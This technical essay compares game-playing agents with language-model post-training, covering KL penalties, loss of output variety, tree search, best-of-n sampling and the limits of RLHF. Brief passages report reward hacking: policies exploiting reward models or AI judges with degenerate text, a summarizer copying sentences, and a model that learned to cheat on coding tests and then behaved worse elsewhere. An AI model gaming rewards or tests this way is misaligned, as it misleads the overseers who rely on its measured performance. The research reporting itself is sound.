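A KL penalty works against both kinds of drift because it pulls the odds back toward those of the reference policy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a small network that finds paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a penalty, the network reached 100 percent training accuracy, but its variety kept falling afterward until it produced only one path between each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs then fell too. With a penalty, it kept many paths, but its training accuracy was lower.

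In their theorem, the best policy has the same exponential form as before, but the probability that a step leads to a valid path replaces the reward. They conclude that the penalty preserves variety if the base model is reasonably capable. Wang, Shen and colleagues compare the penalty with training without one, which ends in a single path, while GX-Chen and colleagues compare it with an ideal policy that uses every good answer often. This difference explains why their conclusions seem to conflict. When the reward treats several good answers alike, a sufficiently strong penalty keeps the base model's balance among them, whether the model spreads its probability over several or strongly favors one.

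*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defines success even more loosely. It shows that a KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every action keeps a nonzero probability. In the example above, answer A would meet this definition at β = 0.001, even though its probability would be about 1 in 10⁴².

### Where post-training loses variety

These theories concern RL, but supervised training can reduce a language model's variety more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks from three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two of the versions also went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods mentioned earlier. The RL stage used verifiable rewards and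 no KL penalty. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from reasoning by only two other models, one of them R1, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. Both teachers were reasoning models, so some of the loss that appears under supervised training may have begun with the RL used to train them. RL could also cause a large loss of variety on a particular task. On grade-school mathematics, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

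Some of this loss is desirable, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the drop remained on a test of following instructions and 38 percent on a programming test. In story writing, Think and Instruct won more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model, but their stories resembled one another much more than the base model's did. Think's vocabulary became more varied, so a count of distinct words would not have shown this loss.

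In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also found that supervised training makes models' output less varied. They asked Qwen and Llama models for stories and compared features such as location and genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-trained models wrote less varied ones. In their training runs, models that fit the supervised data more closely produced less varied output, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

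### Do raters prefer typical text?

A rival explanation is that human raters favor familiar wording, so the reward itself favors answers that were already common. Zhang and colleagues described this *typicality bias* in 2025, and *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses it to predict that DPO will reduce a model's variety.

Such a bias would strengthen the base model's preferences. If raters add a bonus of α·log π₀(a) to the reward of answer a, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a) raised to the power 1 + α/β, multiplied by the usual factor for quality. When α equals β, the base model's odds of 9 to 1 between two equally good answers become 81 to 1.

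Typicality bias could explain part of the loss of variety under DPO, but Olmo 3's largest losses came earlier, from imitation. A GPT model, rather than people, made some of Instruct's comparisons, and the experiment with "1" and "2" involved no raters. Human taste may therefore add to the narrowing, but it cannot be the only cause.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

A model that gives one kind of answer by default may still give another on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after post-training. They trained models to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all came to choose the trained side by default, even on topics absent from the training data.

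The models also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. This happened with supervised training, RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made the decline larger. Refusals explained only a small share of the failures. More often, the models could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the models on recognition alone, much of the lost ability returned, while the default preference mostly remained.

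The experiments isolate one-sided training and do not measure how much of this ability commercial models have lost. The StarCraft II agent TStarBot-X had a similar problem. Its play changed little when it was given a different human strategy to follow.

### Remedies in games and in text

AlphaStar's designers protected variety by drawing a strategy z from a human game and rewarding the agent for following it. The closest counterpart in text is the annotation method of Springer and colleagues. During pretraining, each document comes with a short description of features such as its topic and the people in it. Post-training teaches the model to write a good response that fits a given description, but does not update how the model chooses descriptions. In use, the model generates a description and then a matching response. With this method, the model lost about a sixth as much variety as it did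 under ordinary supervised training. Unlike z, the descriptions do not come directly from a human example, and the model is not rewarded for following them. The method also requires changes to pretraining, so developers cannot simply add it to a finished model.

Changing the reward is easier. GX-Chen and colleagues give each good answer a bonus that cancels the base model's preference. If A and B have reference probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and both earn a reward of 1, then at β = 0.02 B receives an extra 0.02·log 9, or 0.044. The best policy then gives each answer half the time. With this change, many runs of the "1" or "2" experiment learned to give both answers almost equally often. On creative questions, the forward KL version produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 under GRPO. On a separate measure of variety in meaning, it scored no higher than GRPO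 and lower than the base model.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the fraction of its group that gave the same answer. If one correct answer appears 12 times among 16 samples and another appears four times, their rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4. The resulting policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original reward, so a mediocre answer with half the top reward would still appear half as often as the best one. The method also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same, which is easier to define for positions on a grid than for essays.

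Other proposals change what the penalty preserves. Huang, Yan and colleagues apply it only to the distribution among correct answers, so that it interferes less with improvements in accuracy. Dierking and colleagues let developers specify how often each perspective should appear, and use an AI judge to check the answers during training. Wang, Shen and colleagues replace the policy gradient with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action and is common in game agents. In their path-finding task, all valid next steps ended up with the same value, so training favored none of them. This worked only when the reward also checked individual steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when it checked only the finished path.

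Prompting requires no retraining, but it recovers less variety. Springer and colleagues asked finished models to brainstorm before writing, or to produce several different stories in one conversation. Asking for several stories helped more than brainstorming, but the results were still less varied than the base model's. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore variety, and Karouzos and colleagues found that doing so lowered accuracy on mathematics and programming by 18 to 32 percent.

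## Human-trained policies as guides for search, in games and in text

RL changes a policy's weights and removes variety that developers have trouble restoring. Search leaves the policy unchanged and improves the choice of action. A search guided by a human-trained policy, as in AlphaGo, has some of the effect of a KL penalty, and this relationship can be stated precisely for Monte Carlo tree search.

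### Tree search as a penalized choice

AlphaGo's search always visits the move with the highest Q + u, where the bonus u favors moves with a high prior probability P and few visits. Its designers chose this formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the resulting visit counts approximately solve a KL-penalized problem. If π(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, the search comes close to maximizing

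Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(P‖π)

When the share of move a rises slightly, this quantity changes at the rate

Q(a) + λ·P(a)/π(a)

Count every move as having one extra visit, and the second term is exactly AlphaGo's bonus, provided that

λ = c·√N / (N + m)

where N is the number of visits so far, m is the number of legal moves and c is the exploration constant. Each new visit therefore goes to the move that raises the penalized total fastest.

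The strength of the penalty depends on c and the length of the search. Once N is much larger than m, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its own evaluations and less on the prior. The table applies this to the three-move example from the first section, with c = 1 and the evaluations held fixed, though they would change in a real search.

| Visits | λ | Move A (value 0.4) | Move B (value 0.5) | Move C (value 0.8) |
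|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 94 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

This is a forward KL divergence because the prior comes first, whereas piKL uses the reverse, KL(π‖τ). A forward penalty lowers the probability of inferior moves less sharply. This suits a search, because a move that looks poor after a few visits will still get more visits, which may show that it is better than it looked.

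A search stays close to human play only if its prior is close to human play. AlphaZero's prior is its network's own latest policy, so the penalty for departing from the prior only keeps each search near the policy from the previous round. R1-Zero's penalty had a similar effect after each reset of its reference model.

Grill and colleagues also tried replacing the visit counts with the exact solution. Visit counts are crude when there are few simulations, because a good move found late in the search needs many more visits before its share reflects its value. The exact version did better than AlphaZero's method on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations.

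### A little search makes a clone more human

Jacob and colleagues used this kind of search to improve imitation policies in chess and Go. The chess policy was the Maia model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go policy was trained on professional games. The networks that evaluated positions were also trained on human games. With 50 simulations per move, the researchers varied c and measured how often the program's first choice matched the human move and how often the program beat the same policy without search.

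| c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 50% (by definition) | 57.8% | 50% (by definition) |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

At c = 1, the program won more than 90 percent of its games in both chess and Go and still predicted human moves better than the raw policy did. At c = 0.5, it was even stronger but less human-like than without search.

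Some of the gain in strength at the weaker settings arose because both programs sampled moves from their probabilities, so the raw policy sometimes played a bad move by chance. When both sampled at a low temperature, which makes such moves rarer, the chess win rate at c = 10 fell from 72 to 62 percent, while at c = 1 it stayed at about 93 percent.

The peak is probably at c = 2 because people calculate, but only a little. An imitation policy may propose a move that loses a piece two turns later. A player rated 1900 would often notice the loss, and a short search also finds it. As c falls, smaller differences in value are enough to override the imitation policy, and the program begins to choose moves based on differences that the player would not see. Running more simulations at the same c weakens the penalty in the same way.

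Two other results support this explanation. The best c was 5 for players rated around 1100 and 1500 but 2 for those rated around 1900, as one would expect if stronger players respond to smaller differences. Search also tended to help more in slower games. For the 1900 group, it added 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 in 15-minute games with 15 seconds added per move, though the sample of slow games was small.

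Strong agents play much less like people when they have no human prior. Jacob and colleagues found that KataGo's networks, which learned through self-play, matched only about 35 to 43 percent of human moves.

### Human-like chess since then

Athul Paul Jacob, who led that work, also helped build Allie, the chess program described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024). Allie was trained as a language model with moves in place of words, starting from GPT-2's weights. It predicts the next move, the winner and how long a person would think, and it runs more simulations when it predicts that a person would take longer. The researchers tested several versions in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The skill gap in the table is the average difference between Allie's playing strength and its opponents' ratings.

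| Version of Allie | Human moves predicted | Average skill gap (Elo) | Performance against 2500-rated players (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 127 | 2136 |
| 50 simulations for every move | 55.9% | 80 | 2318 |
| Simulations in proportion to predicted thinking time, 50 on average | 55.9% | 49 | 2528 |

Search barely changed the share of human moves that Allie predicted correctly, yet it added almost 400 Elo points against the strongest opponents. A few critical moves can decide a game while barely affecting an average over all moves. The share of moves a program predicts correctly is therefore a poor measure of whether it plays at a person's level.

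Maia-3, a network described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), has since surpassed Allie with search on that measure. It predicted 57.1 percent of moves on the same test positions without search and with less than a quarter as many parameters. The network treats each square of the board as a token and adjusts how squares influence one another to suit the position. Its lead over earlier models was larger for higher-rated players, so it may have learned some of what search had provided.

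Search still helps predict the moves of the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which a smaller Maia-3 model gave the highest probabilities. A small additional network then learned from human games how much to adjust those probabilities based on Stockfish's evaluations. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

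Carlson isolated the effect of search by training pairs of networks that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations reduced the prediction loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake that the human player avoided.

Cheating could explain this, since a player who secretly uses Stockfish is easy to predict with Stockfish. Carlson removed known bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which had made up most of the data above 3000, but some cheaters may have escaped detection. A parallel test in Go makes cheating a less likely explanation, because search evidence improved predictions of professional games from 2014–15, before strong Go programs existed, about as much as it did for games from 2025. It made almost no difference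 to predictions of amateur games.

These results qualify the finding that strong search makes a program less human-like. Even a search far stronger than any person, such as Stockfish's, can help predict people's moves if the program learns how much weight to give its evaluations. The chess results do not show at what level of play search stops helping, because Carlson ran Stockfish on few positions from players rated below 2800.

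### Best-of-n sampling

In text, the simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model or a checking program picks one of n answers. The model's weights don't change, but the selection in effect creates a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original model has a simple upper bound.

Arrange all possible answers in order of reward. A single sampled answer falls at some percentile u, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of n answers falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the original model is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹). The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives

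KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If a model has only two equally likely answers and one is better, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The paper also showed that, under the same reward, the chosen answer beats a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

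| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate against one sample, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples controls how far the output distribution moves from the original policy, as 1/β does in RL with a KL penalty, but each further nat takes more samples than the last. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when they trained GPT-2 with RL would take about 60,000 samples. Best-of-n also has to repeat its sampling for every question, whereas RL training is done once.

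*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites several analyses of how closely best-of-n approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, however high the reward model scores it. RL with a KL penalty has no such fixed limit, because the factor exp(r/β) grows with the score.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n can still exploit a faulty reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) find the same problem when they judge the method by how often its answers win comparisons, and they propose a variant that provably avoids it.

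### Judging an answer before it is finished

Best-of-n wastes computation on completing answers that went wrong early. A value network can reduce this waste by estimating how a partial answer will turn out, as AlphaGo's did for an unfinished game.

Many RLHF systems already train a value network. PPO, the RL algorithm used for InstructGPT, uses one to estimate future reward during training, and developers usually discard it afterward. Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over tokens. In four writing tasks, people or automatic measures favored the results over those of the policy alone. The search used the RL-trained policy as its prior, whereas AlphaGo had played better with the imitation policy as its prior.

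Other methods search over larger pieces of text. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models to predict whether an unfinished solution will end in a correct answer. The language model writes several versions of the next block of text, the program keeps those with the highest predicted value, and the process repeats. *ReST-RL* (2025) similarly applies a value model to programming, using it both to guide the search and to choose the final answer. According to Beirami and colleagues, choosing block by block generally needs about a tenth as many samples as ordinary best-of-n to reach the same balance of reward and KL divergence.

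A separate value model is not always necessary. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes Tree-of-Thoughts, which prompts the language model itself to rate each partial solution and then explores the promising ones.

### The Consensus Game

In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) used piKL, the method behind the Diplomacy agents, to choose among a language model's answers. They did this because a model may give one answer when asked a question but rate a different one as correct when asked to judge.

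They turned the two ways of asking into players in a game. A coin toss decides whether the *generator* must give a correct or an incorrect answer, which it picks from a list. The *discriminator* sees only the answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

The players could score perfectly by agreeing on an absurd code. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they might agree that "Nairobi" signals a correct answer and "Honolulu" an incorrect one. Diplomacy agents trained by self-play settled on private conventions for the same reason. As in Diplomacy, the remedy is a KL penalty, here applied to each player for departing from the language model's original probabilities. The method runs piKL for 5,000 rounds, which takes about a fifth of a second for a typical multiple-choice question, and leaves the language model unchanged.

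The table gives accuracy for LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The contrast method compares an answer's likelihood under a prompt for a correct answer with its likelihood under a prompt for an incorrect one. The generator starts with the policy from this method, so the last column shows what the game added.

| Test | Most likely answer | Contrast method | Consensus Game (discriminator) |
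|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 47.3% | 56.5% | 58.3% |
| RACE-High (reading) | 46.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 30.4% | 30.5% | 39.9% |

On the first two tests, LLaMA-7B with the game beat the published scores of a version nine times larger, but most of the improvement was there before the game began. On MMLU, asking the model to judge each answer scored 40.4 percent, slightly more than the game. On grade-school mathematics, the game scored 15.1 percent and a majority vote among the same number of samples scored 14.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The game makes a model's existing judgments more consistent, but unlike AlphaGo's search, it does not look ahead to discover anything new.

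### Why tree search lagged in text

Tree search was essential to AlphaGo but has mattered much less for ordinary text. One obstacle is the number of possibilities. A Go player chooses among about 250 moves, while a language model typically chooses each token from tens of thousands, and an answer may run to thousands of tokens. The policy rules out most of these options immediately, but the remaining branches are often different wordings of the same idea, so a search can use much of its computation on paraphrases.

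Evaluation is the other obstacle. AlphaGo's value network could learn from millions of exact results because the rules of Go determine who won, but an essay has no such result. Even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, a half-finished solution is hard to judge because the model may later correct a mistake.

DeepSeek met both obstacles when it tried to copy AlphaGo's approach while developing R1. Guo and colleagues had the language model divide its reasoning into steps, searched over the steps with a pretrained value model, and then trained both models on the answers the search found, intending to repeat the cycle as AlphaZero does. They kept the search manageable by limiting how far it could expand from each point, but this could trap the model in a poor line of reasoning. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide every step, so the cycle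 did not keep producing better models. They concluded that tree search can help a finished model answer questions, but using it for continual self-improvement remains a major challenge. One laboratory's failure does not rule out the method, and AlphaProof's tree search succeeded in Lean, where a program checks every step.

Reasoning models also offered an alternative form of search. R1-Zero learned through RL to re-examine its earlier steps and try other approaches within a single answer. This needs no separate value network, because the reward for the final answer also trains the model to decide when to go back. Later attempts can use what the model learned from earlier ones, whereas best-of-n generates each sample independently. The drawback is that the model has to write one long answer in sequence and can't generate its attempts in parallel, as best-of-n can.

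Best-of-n, the simplest method, is still widely used in 2026, according to Sriraman and Block. Researchers continue to refine it. For example, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* combines several reward models and adjusts the reference model's temperature to make exploitation less likely. Developers can also combine sampling with written reasoning by having a model produce several long solutions and selecting one.

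## Where the comparison between game agents and language models fails

Like tree search, some other ideas from games carry over poorly to ordinary text. Language models differ from game agents in several ways, and each difference makes some lesson from games less reliable. Some of these differences are shrinking as developers train models on longer tasks with checkable results.

### What the people in the data wanted

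Almost all the players AlphaStar imitated were trying to win, and reinforcement learning later rewarded it for winning. Imitation therefore gave it a rough version of the behavior that reinforcement learning then improved. People write web pages for many different reasons, however, and a base model learns to continue recipes, sales pitches and conspiracy theories. Post-training has to determine what kind of writer the model will be, as well as make it better at the task.

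Turning a text predictor into an assistant can take very little training. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled his surprise that a short round of fine-tuning on text that looked like conversation was enough to produce InstructGPT, and that the model kept its knowledge from pretraining. The base model could presumably already write in an assistant's voice, and fine-tuning made that voice the default.

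Post-training a language model to write as one character makes KL divergence harder to interpret. Suppose one in 1,000 of a base model's continuations of some prompt reads like advice from a helpful expert. A new policy that writes only those continuations makes each of them 1,000 times as likely, so its divergence from the base model is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In Diplomacy, the same divergence would mean choosing orders that people almost never give in that position, while for the language model it means consistently imitating one small group of people.

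Developers avoid much of this problem by using the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The penalty then compares the model with one already trained to act as an assistant, instead of one trained only on general internet text. Game data can also mix different kinds of play, and designers have selected one kind from the mix. Maddison and colleagues' Go network played much better with its rank input set to 9 dan than to 1 dan, and VPT reached diamonds only after extra imitation of early-game videos.

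### Opponents and judges

If AlphaZero had trained only against paid human opponents, from beginners to experts, instead of against itself, those players would have affected what it learned. But it would not have copied them or done what they wanted. It would have learned whatever beat them, including strategies none of them had thought of.

A grader in RLHF has much more direct control over what a model learns than a Go player has over a program that learns from their games. A grader who wants shorter answers can pick the shorter of two. A Go player who wanted the program to play cautiously would have to lose on purpose whenever it played that way, which would teach the program nothing if it was already certain to win. The player would also struggle to give partial credit for a move that was slightly too bold, or to reward a style that only becomes visible over the course of 50 moves.

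The superhuman play of Go programs is a poor reason to expect superhuman ability from RLHF alone. A Go program has to play moves that people cannot answer in order to beat them, while a language model trained with RLHF only has to write responses that graders think are good.

But graders also have weaknesses, and RL can exploit them much as it exploits an opponent's. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because hurried labelers found copies easy to check.

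People can also provide feedback by reporting consequences they experience, without acting as opponents or judges. In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, contrast an expert who rates a cake recipe by predicting the result with a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted.

### Karpathy's argument, and what verifiable rewards change

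Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, asks how AlphaGo would have turned out if DeepMind had trained it with RLHF. People would have chosen the Go position they preferred from each of many pairs. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would have learned to predict their choices, and RL would have trained the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

Karpathy expects that training a Go program with a reward model built from people's comparisons of board positions would fail for two reasons. The positions people prefer don't always lead to a win. Worse, RL would soon find positions unlike any in the comparisons that the reward model happened to score very highly. He reports the same failure in language models, which may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add such examples to the reward model's training data,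 but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. A Go program trained on real wins can keep improving for as long as it trains.

He still considers RLHF useful, because people often find it easier to choose the best of several poems than to write a good one.

DeepSeek's experience supports the point about stopping early, since its researchers used preference-based rewards only in a short final part of R1's training. The Atari experiments give more reason for hope about adding new examples, because new comparisons limited exploitation, though most came from a program with access to the true score.

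In August 2024, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated RL with real rewards on a language model at scale in an open domain. The next year, DeepSeek published its long training run for R1-Zero, which used rewards checked by a program. His second objection mostly doesn't apply to mathematics with known answers, because strange text won't score highly by accident when it is checked against an answer key. His first objection still applies in a weaker form, since code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

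Both objections still apply to the harder cases on his list, such as summarizing an article or telling a joke, which no program can check. Developers may use another language model as the judge, but that judge is also a large network that misjudges some answers. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy described a training run in which the reward jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct.

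By then he also objected that verifiable rewards reinforce every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong ones. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, estimates that a model gains about one bit of information per attempt, even when the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A right-or-wrong result conveys at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits.

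AlphaGo's RL stage had the same problem. AlphaGo Zero largely avoided it because its search produced a training target for every move. Most RL on language models is closer to AlphaGo in this respect.

### Long games and single answers

In StarCraft II, a player who forgets to construct a building in the first few minutes can lose the game because of it thousands of actions later. In ordinary RLHF, the model writes one answer, receives one score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. Two of the main problems in the game systems therefore matter less in this setting. A short answer leaves little room for errors to compound. The model is also unlikely to forget the later stages of a task while practicing the earlier ones, which probably happened to VPT's agent. But good results on single answers are weak evidence of how a model will handle a task that takes hours.

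Reasoning models narrow this gap, because a wrong assumption early in a long chain of reasoning can invalidate everything after it. Training on agent tasks narrows it further, since a model that edits files or operates a browser changes what it will see next, as a player does. Findings about exploration and forgetting in game agents should apply better to such training than they did to RLHF.

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the length of the output. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. Spread over 10,000 tokens, the same total would be 0.001 nats per token, which would let the model move very little from its starting distribution at each step.

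Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep, activity and diet, and adjust its advice based on the results. Game agents offer little evidence about this kind of learning. AlphaStar started each game afresh and stopped learning when its training ended, as most language models do.

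### Can a language model do without human data?

AlphaZero's success suggests that human data is only a way to get started, and that developers will eventually drop it. Language-model developers have dropped only some of it. R1-Zero used no supervised examples, but it still relied on pretraining on human text.

A reward for correct answers would be almost useless to a language model that had not first been trained to imitate text. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because somebody wins every game, however badly both sides play. A program can also work out how to play Go well from the rules alone, but nobody can write down rules from which it could work out history or medicine.

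Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed one more human contribution, the training questions. A single language model writes coding tasks and then solves them. Each task leaves out a program, its input or its output, and the model has to work out the missing part. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct result and later checks the model's answer.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful tasks. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. AlphaStar's matchmaking similarly favored hard opponents, though it did not exclude those an agent never beat. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

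The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.4 percent on coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to the data for RL, because the starting model had already learned from human text and code. The size of the improvement depended on the starting model. A version with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2, while a Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2.

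Training without people has another limit, familiar from Diplomacy. Agents that talk only to one another would be very unlikely to develop English, and Bakhtin and colleagues add that this would be true even with unlimited computing power. They write that attempts to build cooperative agents without human data have had some success in simplified settings but have not matched people in large ones. This argument applies to a chatbot but much less to a program that writes formal proofs, because a proof checker applies only its published rules.

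Silver and Sutton make the strongest case for moving beyond human data. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but doubt that it can surpass them in important fields. They write that models have already used most of the high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new discoveries. They also argue that human ratings limit an agent's performance, because it cannot learn a strategy whose value the raters fail to see.

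Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. Either would need contact with the world to go further. They therefore want rewards based on measured results, such as exam scores for a tutor or the strength of a new material for a science agent. Users would influence which measurements count, and their feedback would correct bad choices over time. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents may be harder to interpret and give people fewer chances to intervene.

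Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Patel replies that AlphaGo became superhuman even though it started from human games. He borrows AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel, which is limited but which societies needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Pretrained models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL, and Patel points out that nobody knows how to train a model to do this from scratch.

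Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, questions whether AlphaZero is a useful guide, because Go is simple and closed compared with the real world. He also rejects animals as examples of learning from nothing, because a newborn zebra can run within a few dozen minutes and evolution must have supplied most of that skill. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody can repeat.

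AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics, imitated human proofs before it generated its own, so it fits the opposing view equally well. So far, the evidence favors learning from experience after imitation and does not show that experience can replace pretraining. Human raters may also limit models less than it seems, because people can recognize work better than their own, as they did with the machine-written summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence and then build successors of the kind Sutton proposes.

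### How much computing power goes into RL

AlphaProof used thousands of times as much compute for RL as for imitating human proofs, while InstructGPT's RL stage used only a small fraction of the compute used for its pretraining. If RL changes a pretrained language model only slightly, the model should stay closer to its human data than the game agents did, and developers should see fewer of the unfamiliar strategies that made AlphaGo Zero famous.

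Language-model developers have been using more reinforcement learning (RL). RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared learning to predict to a cake and RL to the cherry on top. The lecture adds that RL on agent tasks may take more computing power than a cherry suggests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that major gains were coming from more RL and that the laboratories were "laser focused" on expanding it.

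Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more computing power for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. A specialized coding model may not be typical, though, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that data on the scaling of RL are thin.

RL's share of training also depends on whether one counts operations or cost. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20 percent, because RL spends much of its time generating answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so a model with half its training operations in RL would have two-thirds of its training cost there.

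A small amount of RL can have a large effect. After three weeks of imitation, one day of self-play made AlphaGo's policy much stronger, and InstructGPT's brief RL stage raised its ratings substantially. The amount of RL is therefore only a very rough guide to how much a model will change.

### Habits that spread to other tasks

Game results make a flawed reward look easier to contain than it is in a language model. A flaw in a Go program can affect only how it plays Go, and OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled for points, had no other tasks for that behavior to affect. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so a reward on one task can change its behavior on others. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to code.

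Useful skills can spread too. Zhao and colleagues' models trained only on coding tasks, yet their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on curated coding tasks gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. That contrast is partly a matter of where the models started, as the average scores in mathematics show:

| Starting model | Coding tasks used in RL | Before RL | After RL |
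|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Curated (two models) | 23.9 | 27.5 and 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Written by the model itself | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Curated (four models) | 37.0 | 33.5 to 37.4 |
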